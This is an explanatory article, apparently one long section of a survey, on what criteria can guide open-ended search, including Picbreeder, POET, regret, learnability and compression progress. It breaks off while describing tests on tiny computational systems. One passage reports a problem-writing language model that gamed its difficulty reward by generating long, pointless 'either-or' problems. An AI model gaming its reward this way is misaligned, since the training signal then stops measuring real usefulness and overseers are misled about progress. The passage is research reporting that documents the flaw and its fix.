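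Ratings are a crude measure of what someone senses when choosing a picture to breed from. Still, the story of the Car suggests a more modest ability than foresight. Stanley recognised a car only when it began to appear in the alien face, and then changed direction.

A lineage can also gain the potential for interesting descendants without anyone noticing. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune point out in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) that users are unlikely to publish descendants that add nothing interesting. Pictures that vary in attractive ways will therefore leave more published descendants, even if each user only picks what looks good at the time.

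The success stories suffer from survivorship bias, since people tell them because they ended well. They don't show how many interesting starts led nowhere. The book describes how Nintendo tried taxis, instant rice and short-stay hotels before it found toys and video games, but a company that went bankrupt by following its whims would not make an inspiring example. The book also cites a study in which nearly two thirds of adults credited chance with some part of their career choice, but that doesn't show whether people who planned their careers did worse.

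Picbreeder has the same gap. Secretan and colleagues left every series that a user abandoned out of their statistics, so one can't calculate how often following an interest succeeded. The comparison with random selection suggests that human choices made a real difference to the pictures, but it doesn't show that the choosers had any foresight.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't necessarily follow that interest should guide the search, because other rules can also collect useful stepping stones. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compared three automatic searches for robot designs. With MAP-Elites, the ancestors of the final robots covered far more of the space of designs than with the other two searches, and the coverage and quality of a robot's ancestry predicted its performance well. No person judged the robots during the search,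 though people had chosen the features used to compare them.

It also matters whose interest guides the search. Stanley and Lehman want many people to follow different tastes, and they warn against consensus. On Picbreeder, one user published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection in 2010, and the ten most productive users made over half of the top-rated ones. More searching didn't reliably produce pictures that people liked better, as the correlation between a picture's total generations and its average rating was only 0.088.

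### Impressiveness as a substitute

If people can't look at everything, a program might be able to measure what they admire. Lehman and Stanley (2012) proposed in *Beyond Open-Endedness* that impressiveness be treated as a separate property, because artificial worlds can pass the tests for open-endedness without impressing anyone. They called an artifact impressive if it was hard to make and people can easily see that it was.

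They derived two measures from this definition: rarity, which is how seldom such an artifact turns up, and re-creation effort, which is how hard it is to produce again. When they applied these to evolved pictures, the measures separated different reward schemes in a way that matched intuition.

Both measures still depend on how someone chooses to measure behaviour. Any particular screen of static is extremely rare and hard to reproduce exactly, so it could outrank the Skull unless the program treats all static alike.

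The 2011 experiment also shows how much the estimated effort depends on the method of re-creation. The Warp took five generations to evolve on Picbreeder and the Butterfly took 90, yet all 20 attempts to re-evolve each image failed. Gradient descent, however, can easily redraw the Butterfly. These measures may help sort a large collection, but Lehman and Stanley still relied on human intuition to check that the sorting made sense.

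### Inside the networks

Following what people find interesting might also affect how well an artifact can serve as a stepping stone. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the networks behind three Picbreeder images (the Skull, a butterfly and an apple) with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images.

They first converted each evolved network into an equivalent one with regular layers, because gradient descent had failed to draw the Skull with the original wiring. They then gave each converted network random connection strengths and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the original picture. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals.

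Every neuron in these networks produces a value at each point, so each one's contribution can be drawn. In the Picbreeder Skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the final output.

In the evolved networks, changing a single connection could make the Skull open its mouth or wink, or make the apple's stem swing. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the Skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network draws the two sides of the face separately instead of reusing one set of instructions, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

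The disorder persisted when they used a more conventional type of neuron, and when they varied the Skull networks in random directions instead of one connection at a time. They chose which examples to illustrate, but also published the full set of changes for all three images.

They attribute the difference to the order in which features appeared. Symmetry appeared in the Skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, and people kept it, perhaps because they find symmetry attractive. Everything that came later was built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing in the process favored learning symmetry first.

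This is a plausible account of how selection by interest could produce better stepping stones, but three pictures can't establish it, and all three were successes that someone selected from thousands. There is more evidence about the evolved networks, since Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found well-organised networks to be common on Picbreeder. The evidence about trained networks comes only from the three cases, and each was trained on a single picture, with nothing to indicate how a skull, for example, might vary. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls, which might produce a tidier network.

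The comparison also changes several things at once. People selected the Picbreeder networks without a fixed target, but the networks started small, grew gradually and went through many rounds of mutation, and any of these differences could have helped. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters more than NEAT does, because the networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved toward targets were larger than the originals. That evidence is weak, since the longer runs may explain some of the extra size.

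They also suggest that large language models may have the same hidden disorder. In one of their examples, GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, a mistake GPT-4 did not make. Such errors are consistent with the idea, but they don't show whether a different way of choosing what to learn would have prevented them.

A more direct test of human interest would be to evolve networks with NEAT under three selection rules (human choice, novelty and chance) and then vary their connections in the same way. If the networks selected for novelty were as well organised as the Picbreeder ones, the benefit would come from searching without a target, and people would not be essential.

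## Solvable difficulty as the criterion: POET

Novelty search and Picbreeder's visitors select artifacts for how they behave or look. A program can instead select problems by how hard they are for the current solvers. A child who can add single digits learns little from more of the same sums and nothing from calculus, so the useful problems are the ones the child gets partly right.

Under this criterion, better solvers lead to harder problems, which in turn lead to better solvers. When the solvers master a problem, similar problems become too easy to keep, and some problems that were too hard before become solvable. Nobody has to set a final goal, because the program uses only the solvers' scores to decide what to keep.

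### Mazes and robots that evolve together

Minimal criterion coevolution, a 2017 algorithm by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, applies this idea to mazes. A robot can reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze can reproduce if at least one robot solves it. In a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the robots kept evolving to solve them.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two weaknesses in the earlier maze algorithm. It gives a robot that has solved a maze no incentive to solve it better, and it discards any maze that no current robot can solve, even if one could solve it after a little practice. Mazes therefore get harder only when a random change adds difficulty but leaves the maze solvable by at least one current robot. POET lets solvers practice, and it keeps problems that they can't solve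 yet but seem likely to learn to solve.

### How POET works

Wang and colleagues tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course from left to right. A neural network reads 24 sensor values and controls four motors at the hips and knees. A short list of numbers describes each course: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. At each moment the walker earns

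reward = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body tilt − 0.00035 × motor effort

If the walker falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

POET begins with one environment-agent pair, which consists of a flat course and a walker with random connection strengths. It then repeats these steps, some more often than others:

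1. **Choose parents.** A course may reproduce if its walker scores at least 200, which usually means that the walker gets to the end.
2. **Mutate.** The program makes 512 changed copies of the eligible courses. A mutation might make the stumps 0.2 units taller or the gaps 0.4 units wider. Each new course gets a copy of its parent's walker.
3. **Apply the minimal criterion.** The program keeps a new course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it.
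4. **Rank by novelty.** It calculates each remaining course's novelty as novelty search does, with *k* = 5, by comparing the numbers that describe it with those of all current and retired courses.
5. **Admit.** Starting with the most novel course, the program tries out every current walker on it and assigns it the best one. It then checks the 50–300 range again, in case a walker from elsewhere finds the course too easy. It admits courses up to a fixed limit, and retires the oldest ones when there are more than 20. (One passage of the paper gives a different rule, which admits the lowest-scoring courses first.)
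6. **Optimise.** Every walker trains on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the connection strengths toward the copies that scored well.
7. **Transfer.** At intervals, the program tries each walker on all the other courses, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

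Suppose POET makes three mutated copies of a course with stumps. The original course's walker scores −60 on the copy with taller stumps, 140 on the one with an added gap, and 310 on the one with lower stumps. POET keeps only the copy with the gap. The walker hasn't solved it, but a score of 140 suggests that it gets partway through, so more training may enable it to finish.

### From flat ground to stumps and back

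In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. This worked well enough on flat ground, and more training did not get it to stand up. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps and gave it a copy of the crouching walker, which could move forward but often tripped.

Over the next several hundred iterations, the walker on the stumps learned to stand and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this walker on the original flat course, where it beat and replaced the crouching walker. It then improved to a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off and trained the crouching walker for 3,000 iterations, it reached only 309.

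A harder course had thus led to a better way of crossing an easy one. A walker that stands is presumably also a better starting point for courses later derived from the flat one, but the example doesn't show this. The evidence that transfer lets POET reach harder courses is that all three runs with transfer solved courses in the hardest category, while three further runs without it solved none.

### POET against direct training and a hand-made curriculum

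Wang and colleagues next asked whether a walker could learn POET's courses without POET. They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, using the same optimisation method. They made five attempts per course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps.

| Course | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
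| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers typically moved forward and then froze in front of the first serious obstacle. Stopping avoided the 100-point penalty for a fall, so every small step toward jumping made the score worse. This is the same kind of deception that trapped the maze robots in the cul-de-sac.

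The second comparison used a hand-made curriculum. The walker began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the program moved some of the obstacle settings one step closer to their values in the target course. Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps of at least 2.4 units, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. A "challenging" course meets one, a "very challenging" course two, and an "extremely challenging" course all three. In the standard version of the walking test, the corresponding values are 2, 3 and 1.

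They chose 18 targets from three POET runs, each taking about ten days on 256 processor cores, and gave the curriculum five attempts at each target. The curriculum often solved the courses rated challenging but could not match POET on the two harder levels.

These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. POET isn't guaranteed to reach a course chosen in advance. The curriculum was also given only as much training as POET used along the target's own line of ancestors, which excluded training on courses that led elsewhere. Still, the same optimisation method failed alone and succeeded within POET, so the method was capable of solving these courses. The failed walkers lacked a suitable starting point, which POET found by training on many courses and testing which skills carried over.

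### Comparing courses by how they rank the walkers

The 2019 version of POET measured a course's novelty from the numbers that described it, so applying POET to another kind of problem would have meant inventing a new list of numbers. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this measure with one that uses only the walkers' scores. Two courses count as different if the walkers rank in a different order on each.

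The program runs all current and archived walkers on each course. It caps very low and very high scores at fixed bounds, since these indicate outright failure or mastery, then replaces the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

For example, take three walkers. Walker A keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

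| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slight slope | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stumps | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The slope is at distance 0 from flat ground, even if the two look different, because it doesn't change the order. The stumps are at distance √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.22. On the original obstacle courses, the new measure produced the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made one but required about 82% more computation.

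This allowed much more varied terrain. Enhanced POET draws the ground with a small neural network of the kind that draws Picbreeder's pictures, and it also evolves the network with NEAT. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The early courses are flat or sloping, and later ones can have almost any shape. Nobody needs to specify in advance which features of these shapes matter.

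Wang and colleagues also made transfer stricter. A visiting walker now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. Successful replacements fell from about 50% of attempts to 22%, while POET reached the same difficulty with a fifth less computation. Many of the earlier replacements therefore probably resulted from lucky scores and weren't useful.

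### ANNECS: counting new problems solved

A search without a target has no obvious measure of progress. Enhanced POET introduced one called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When the program creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the agents that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
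- An agent in the run eventually solves it.

If a run creates 100 courses, of which 30 fail the first condition and 20 others remain unsolved, its ANNECS is 50. The first condition excludes challenges that old agents can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones. The count can't fall, so a flat curve means the run has stopped producing new challenges that it can solve.

Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of POET over five runs each. The original's count kept pace at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line until about 30,000 iterations, then slightly more slowly, and was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

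They attribute the original's plateau to its limited terrain. That is plausible, but the comparison also changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule. They repeated the earlier tests with 15 new target courses, two optimisation methods and a curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat to full height. Direct training and the curriculum could solve courses from early in POET's runs, but did significantly worse than POET on the late ones.

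ANNECS uses much the same test of difficulty as the search, so a rising count is good evidence that the search still meets its own standard, but not that the new courses are worth having.

### What people still decide

Enhanced POET no longer needs a hand-made list of differences between courses, but people still make several other choices:

- **The terrain.** The encoding determines which problems can exist. Every problem in POET is a strip of ground to cross, even in the enhanced version.
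- **The body.** The walker always has two legs of the same size, which limits how wide a gap it can jump.
- **The reward.** The penalties for tilting and for motor effort express a view of what good walking looks like.
- **The thresholds.** Wang and colleagues picked 230 points for a solved course because walkers with that score looked reasonably efficient to them. They also set the 50–300 range by hand.

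*TerraLingua* (2026) objects that POET still optimises a predefined objective, namely completing the task. This is true of each walker on its own course, but POET is more open-ended than ordinary training because the sequence of courses has no such objective.

These choices also explain the plateau. In the original version, a gap can't be wider than 10 units or a stump taller than 5, and there are only a few kinds of obstacle to combine. Once POET has tried most of the combinations that the walker can manage, nearly every new course is either a close variant of an old one or too hard. The enhanced encoding can produce any landscape, but Wang and colleagues expect that its count will also flatten eventually, when no new course is left that the walker could physically cross.

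One response is to let the body change as well. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) combined POET with an evolutionary algorithm that could make each leg segment up to 75% larger or smaller. This produced more varied bodies than evolution on flat ground or in a hand-made curriculum of five courses. But the walkers from the hand-made curriculum did best on the hardest unseen courses. POET's courses hadn't become very difficult in the time available, and its walkers did well mainly on courses similar to their own. Enhanced POET's walkers were also specialists, and none could solve most of the first 80 courses in a run.

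Another response is to use a richer source of problems. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes LLM-POET, in which a language model writes new environments for soft robots.

### Later ways to measure useful difficulty

The hand-set score range was an early target for improvement. Researchers in unsupervised environment design, a field that generates training environments automatically, often use regret instead:

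regret = best possible score − the agent's score

An impossible course has no regret, because even the best walker would fail it, and neither does a fully mastered one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which mutates courses as POET does but keeps those with high estimated regret. It trains one generalist instead of a population of specialists. ACCEL reached courses of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps and no reward for novelty. Its walker solved 12% of newly generated extremely challenging courses, while two other methods that train a single walker solved 1 to 2%. It rarely succeeded on courses modelled on POET's own hardest ones, which suggests that specialists may still get further on a particular course.

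Regret can't be calculated exactly in a complex environment because nobody knows the best possible score, so programs have to estimate it. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two common estimates on 2,500 robot navigation levels and found that they didn't reliably pick out levels that the agent could solve only sometimes. Much of the training went into levels the agent had already mastered. *PACE* (2026) notes that even true regret can favour levels beyond the learner's current reach, since a level has high regret if an expert could solve it but the learner can't make a start on it.

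Rutherford and colleagues propose a simpler score for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, then

learnability = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The learnability score multiplies the agent's success rate, which is the chance of a success to learn from, by its failure rate, which is the room left for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a 90% success rate and to zero if the agent always or never succeeds. The method tests the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it partly on the most learnable ones. It outperformed the existing methods in four test domains. A stated limitation is that random generation may hardly ever produce a valid level when the space of possible levels is very large. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels by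 learnability.

A success rate of zero is ambiguous when a system generates both the tasks and the tests of success. *LegoEnv* (2026) examined 1,324 generated environments that a strong model had failed in all eight attempts. In 52% of them, the checker required something that the task had not specified, and in another 23% the simulated world was incomplete or inconsistent. Only 25% were sound tasks that were too hard for the model. POET avoids this problem by using the same simple test for every course, but this is also part of why it is limited to obstacle courses.

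### Difficult but pointless

A difficulty score doesn't measure how useful a problem is. If a walker scores 140 both on a course with a staircase and on one with an arbitrary pattern of bumps that catches its left foot, the minimal criterion treats the two courses alike. Most people would say the staircase teaches a more useful skill because they know about buildings, but the program has no such information. Comparing how the walkers rank on each course doesn't show which is more useful either, since odd bumps can change the ranking as much as stairs can.

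The same goes for learnability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the score measures neither novelty nor variety in meaning, so an agent could still rearrange silverware forever. Some methods add a measure of difference to avoid such repetition. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes two, one based on the distance between environments and the other on which situations the learner has already experienced. These help with variety but don't ensure that the problems are useful.

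*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring usefulness. It gives priority to a task if other tasks became easier after the agent trained on it. Together with a better estimate of regret, this raised the average success rate on unseen mazes by 22% relative to ACCEL, while using 6% more computing time. The method can look for stepping stones without asking a person. However, it only measures help with tasks already in the collection, so pointless tasks that made one another easier would also score well.

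Mathematics provides a clear example of difficulty failing as a criterion. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a language model write problems and another try to prove them, using the proof-checking language Lean to check the proofs. The problem-writer got no reward if all eight attempts failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, its reward was the share of attempts that failed, so hard but solvable problems got the highest reward. Over a long run, it learned to write long, convoluted statements, over 80% of which ended in an "either this or that" conclusion. These problems were suitably difficult but did little to help the solver with the real problems it was meant to learn to solve.

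Bailey and colleagues fixed this by adding a third copy of the model as a guide. The guide scored each new problem on how relevant it was to an unsolved problem and how cleanly it was stated, and the program multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. The either-or problems stayed rare, and after 200 rounds the small model had solved more problems than a model almost a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each problem. But Bailey and colleagues had to read the generated problems during a long trial run, look for flaws, and rewrite the guide's instructions so that problems with those flaws got lower scores. What counted as relevant was also fixed, because the unsolved problems came from a list of 3,323 that they had prepared beforehand.

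## Learning progress and compression as the criterion

A success rate doesn't show whether a learner is getting better. Someone guessing coin tosses is right about half the time, and a child learning to read may also get half the words right, but only the child will improve with practice. Several criteria therefore reward change in the learner instead of a suitable level of difficulty.

Under these criteria, how interesting something is depends on the learner as well as the object. The same sum can be interesting to a child and dull to an accountant. A program can calculate how interesting it is to a given learner from that learner's own records, without asking anyone. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic motivation because they depend on what happens inside the learner rather than on success at an assigned task.

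### Five definitions

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, review the main proposals. Each one measures something different:

- **Rarity:** how seldom the learner has met anything like the object.
- **Prediction error:** how badly the learner predicts it.
- **Information gain:** how much it changes the learner's beliefs. If a learner gives two explanations equal odds and an observation rules one out, the gain is one bit.
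- **Learning progress:** how much the learner's performance on it has changed recently.
- **Compression progress:** how much it lets the learner shorten its description of everything it has seen, including the length of the rules it uses.

Learning progress and compression progress can differ. If a learner memorises a page of random digits, its success at reciting them rises from 0 to 100%, which is a lot of learning progress. But the digits can't be stored in any less space, so there is no compression progress.

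We can compare all five by imagining a simple learner that watches four screens and tries to predict what each will show next. One shows random static. One shows a lamp that never changes, which the learner has already learned to predict. One shows the digits of π, which follow a rule that this learner can't find. The last shows a bouncing ball, and the learner is starting to predict its path.

| Criterion | Static | Lamp (mastered) | Digits of π (impossible) | Ball (being learned) |
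|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | stays high | low | stays high | falls with each viewing |
| Prediction error | stays high | low | stays high | high, then falls |
| Information gain | about zero | zero | about zero | high |
| Learning progress | zero | zero | zero | high |
| Compression progress | zero | zero | zero | high |

Only the last three criteria single out the ball. Rarity also depends on which things are counted as the same. If the program treats all static as one kind of picture, static soon becomes common. But someone has to choose that grouping, just as with the behaviour measure in novelty search.

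### The noisy-screen problem

Jürgen Schmidhuber's earliest reward for artificial curiosity was prediction error. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a 1990 system that rewarded an agent in proportion to its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that large errors would shrink with practice. Errors on random data never shrink, so the agent can collect reward forever by watching static, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, and a 1995 version used information gain.

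Prediction error became popular again in 2017, partly because learning progress, the alternative, was hard to compute. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) reports that there was then no known practical way to measure it. In the paper's example, an agent that tried to predict every pixel while watching leaves move in the wind would stay curious about them forever. The paper proposes predicting only the features of the scene that the agent can control or that can affect the agent.

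This fix fails when the agent can change the channel on a noisy television. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) added such a television to a maze. The picture now depended on the agent's actions, and learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. According to the same paper, a weak learning algorithm or a partial view can make events just as unpredictable even when the world isn't random.

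*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the 1990 idea, rewarding prediction error, with the 1991 idea, rewarding improvement, in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the grid the patterns are fixed, so an agent can learn them, and in the other half they change at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the learnable half was 7.11 for the agent rewarded for prediction error and 2.94 for the one rewarded for improvement. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random half, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the fixed patterns.

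Rewarding improvement solves the problem only if the program can measure improvement. Large sequence models can learn from examples in their input without retraining, so one hope was that a program could measure improvement by comparing their predictions with and without a new observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that in general this comparison can't give an unbiased estimate of learning progress from the model's prediction errors. The comparison does work in a broad class of problems where the order of events doesn't matter, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

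### Measuring learning progress on tasks

Progress is easier to measure on tasks that a learner either passes or fails. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, keep two running averages of the success rate for each task. The fast average follows recent results, and the slow average follows the fast one:

fast = (1 − α) × previous fast + α × latest success rate

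slow = (1 − α) × previous slow + α × new fast

learning progress = |fast − slow|

The number α sets how quickly the averages move. In the example below, α is 0.5, and both averages start at the learner's success rate before the first round. For the task being learned, that rate starts at 0% and then rises to 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Task | Success over three rounds | Fast | Slow | Learning progress | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
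|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a coin toss | 50, 50, 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 100, 100, 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0, 0, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Being learned | 20, 40, 60% | 0.425 | 0.2875 | 0.1375 | 0.24 |

The last column shows the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues proposed, which is higher for the coin toss than for the task being learned. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a realistic case from Minecraft, where an agent can collect jungle wood only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate will never exceed 20%, even when it has nothing left to learn, and a rule that selects tasks with middling success rates may keep selecting this one.

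Real success rates fluctuate, so the coin toss would not score exactly zero. If the averages move too fast, the program mostly measures noise, and if they move too slowly, it misses recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues also give extra weight to progress on tasks with low success rates, because they want the agent to learn many tasks rather than perfect a few. About 90% of practice goes to the 20% of tasks with the highest scores.

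They tested this in Minecraft by asking an agent to obtain one of 107 items within five minutes. An item counted as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time.

| Training method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Tasks chosen at random | 17 |
| Plus a bonus for collecting any item on the list | 43 |
| Bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Same bonus, with tasks chosen by learning progress | 82 |

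Most of the gain came from the bonuses, while choosing tasks by learning progress added about 12 items. Kanitscheider and colleagues ran each method in full only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs.

The formula takes the absolute value so that tasks the agent is forgetting also score highly. A version that counted only improvements learned 79 items but went through repeated cycles of forgetting. For example, when the agent got better at collecting saplings, the program sent it to the surface more often, and it improved at other surface tasks too. The program then chose those tasks even more often, while the agent forgot how to mine.

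Learning progress on a task doesn't measure what else the task makes possible. In Minecraft, an iron pickaxe matters mainly for what it lets the player mine afterwards. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a language model's estimate of a task's later value to the measured progress on that task. The criterion then depends partly on a model that learned from people, although the model estimates how useful a task is, not how interesting.

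### Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress

Schmidhuber's theory covers everything a learner observes, not only tasks it can pass or fail. The learner stores its whole history and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Each time it finds one, its reward is the number of bits saved.

Take a learner that records how far an apple has fallen after each of 100 ticks of a clock. In suitable units, the distances are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 10,000. Each number fits in 14 bits, so the list takes 1,400 bits. The description can get shorter in two steps:

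1. The learner notices that the gaps between the numbers are small (3, 5, 7 and so on, up to 199). It stores the gaps in 8 bits each, plus perhaps 40 bits of instructions for adding them up. The total is 840 bits, and the reward is 560.
2. It notices that every distance is the square of the tick number. A program that prints the first 100 squares might take 100 bits, so the reward is another 740.

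If the learner then watches a second apple fall the same way, the rule already covers it, so there is almost nothing left to compress and the apple is boring. A new law that also explained the moon's motion would be interesting again.

Schmidhuber uses the same idea to separate beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter, so interest is the rate of change of beauty. A dark room is boring because the observer can already describe it in a few bits, and a screen of static is boring because no shorter description exists. Music can also bore you because you have heard the song ten times in a row and can predict it, or because the style is so unfamiliar that you can't yet pick up any pattern it may have.

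The theory is meant to explain art, science and jokes, but the evidence from human behaviour is thin. Schmidhuber cites an experiment in which information gain predicted some patterns of visual attention better than earlier measures. Otherwise the 2008 paper relies mostly on anecdotes, and it proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

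Compression progress is also hard to compute, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data. A discovery system has to use the shortest description that its particular compressor can find. With a neural network, one can approximate the total description length by testing the network on each example before training on it and adding up the errors.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

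Learning progress and compression progress can be measured only after the learner has studied an object. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that this is too late for an open-ended system, which has far more objects to choose from than it can study. A useful criterion has to estimate how much is left to learn about an object. This is also closer to the everyday meaning of "interesting", which we often use for things that seem to have more to discover in them.

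A system could train a second model to predict the learner's progress, but this is difficult because the correct predictions change as the learner improves, and finding each one may require a full round of training. When the learner trains on many examples together, it is also hard to tell which ones helped. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress on an object is enough to predict future progress.

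They encode what the system already knows, together with the new object, as a single string of bits, *x*. The string's profile is a graph showing, for each number of steps *r*, the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *r* steps. The graph can only stay level or fall as *r* grows, and each drop is a breakthrough in compression.

For example, 1,000 digits of π starting at the billionth digit take about 3,300 bits to store directly and very little time to print. A program that calculates π could be only a few hundred bits long, but it would have to run for a very long time to reach those digits. The profile therefore stays near 3,300 bits for a long stretch and then falls steeply. Someone who saw only the flat part would have to guess whether a drop was coming.

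### Why long stagnation is a bad sign

To calculate the odds, Herrmann and Schmidhuber divide each description into rules and leftover detail. In the apple example, the law is the rule and any measurement errors are leftover detail. If a learner only memorises, each bit added to the rules removes one bit of detail, so the total stays the same. If the total falls, the rules have removed more bits of detail than they added.

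Suppose the best description so far is 100 bits long, with 20 bits of rules and 80 bits of detail. The learner has checked all rules shorter than 30 bits and found nothing better. The stagnation length is the distance from the last drop in description length to the limit of the search, here 30 − 20 = 10 bits.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber now count strings, using an earlier theorem about how many strings have a given profile. About 2<sup>80</sup> strings fit the record and never improve, because the 80 bits of detail can be anything. A string that does improve later needs at least 30 bits of rules and a total below 100, which leaves fewer than 70 bits of detail. There are only about 2<sup>70</sup> of those. If all the strings are equally likely, then

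chance of a further drop ≈ 2<sup>70</sup> / 2<sup>80</sup> = 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000

In general, the chance is about 2 to the power of minus the stagnation length, so after 20 bits without progress it is about one in a million. If a drop does come, it will probably come soon after the current limit.

The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter in this calculation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical methods, including that of Kanitscheider and colleagues, which favour the tasks with the *largest* recent progress. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because when a task stops improving, the gap between its fast and slow averages also shrinks roughly exponentially, although it starts higher if the last improvement was large.

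The theorem is also less precise than the example suggests, because its exponent includes an unspecified term that can grow with the logarithm of the string's length. For a million-bit string, that logarithm is about 20, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million or more. The theorem is informative only when the stagnation is much longer than that.

### Three assumptions about the world

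The odds depend on which strings the learner is likely to meet, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe with a prior, a probability for every possible string. They compare three:

- **The length prior** treats the world as a monkey typing random bits. All strings of the same length are equally likely, as in the calculation above.
- **The algorithmic prior** has the monkey type a random *program* and takes whatever it prints. Strings with short programs are more likely, even if the programs are slow.
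- **The speed prior** also penalises long running times, so it favours strings that a short program can print quickly.

The table applies their formulas to the 100-bit example, leaving out the unspecified term.

| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Expected final length if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 1 in 1,000 | 98 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 69 times higher | 65 bits |
| Speed | about zero | about 65 bits |

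Under the algorithmic prior, a drop is more likely and larger, so the expected saving is about 1,200 times what it is under the length prior. The chance of a drop still falls exponentially as stagnation continues, but a learner with this prior has much more reason to keep going. A learner with the speed prior would stop immediately, because that prior implies it would already have found any better description.

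### Tests on very small computers

Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked these trends on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps:

- **2-tag systems** repeatedly remove two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end, depending on the first symbol. There were about 120 million programs.
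- **Rule 110** updates a row of black and white cells, setting each one according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There were about 34 million starting patterns on a ring of 512 cells.
- **Brainfuck** is a programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven. There were about 2.3 billion programs.

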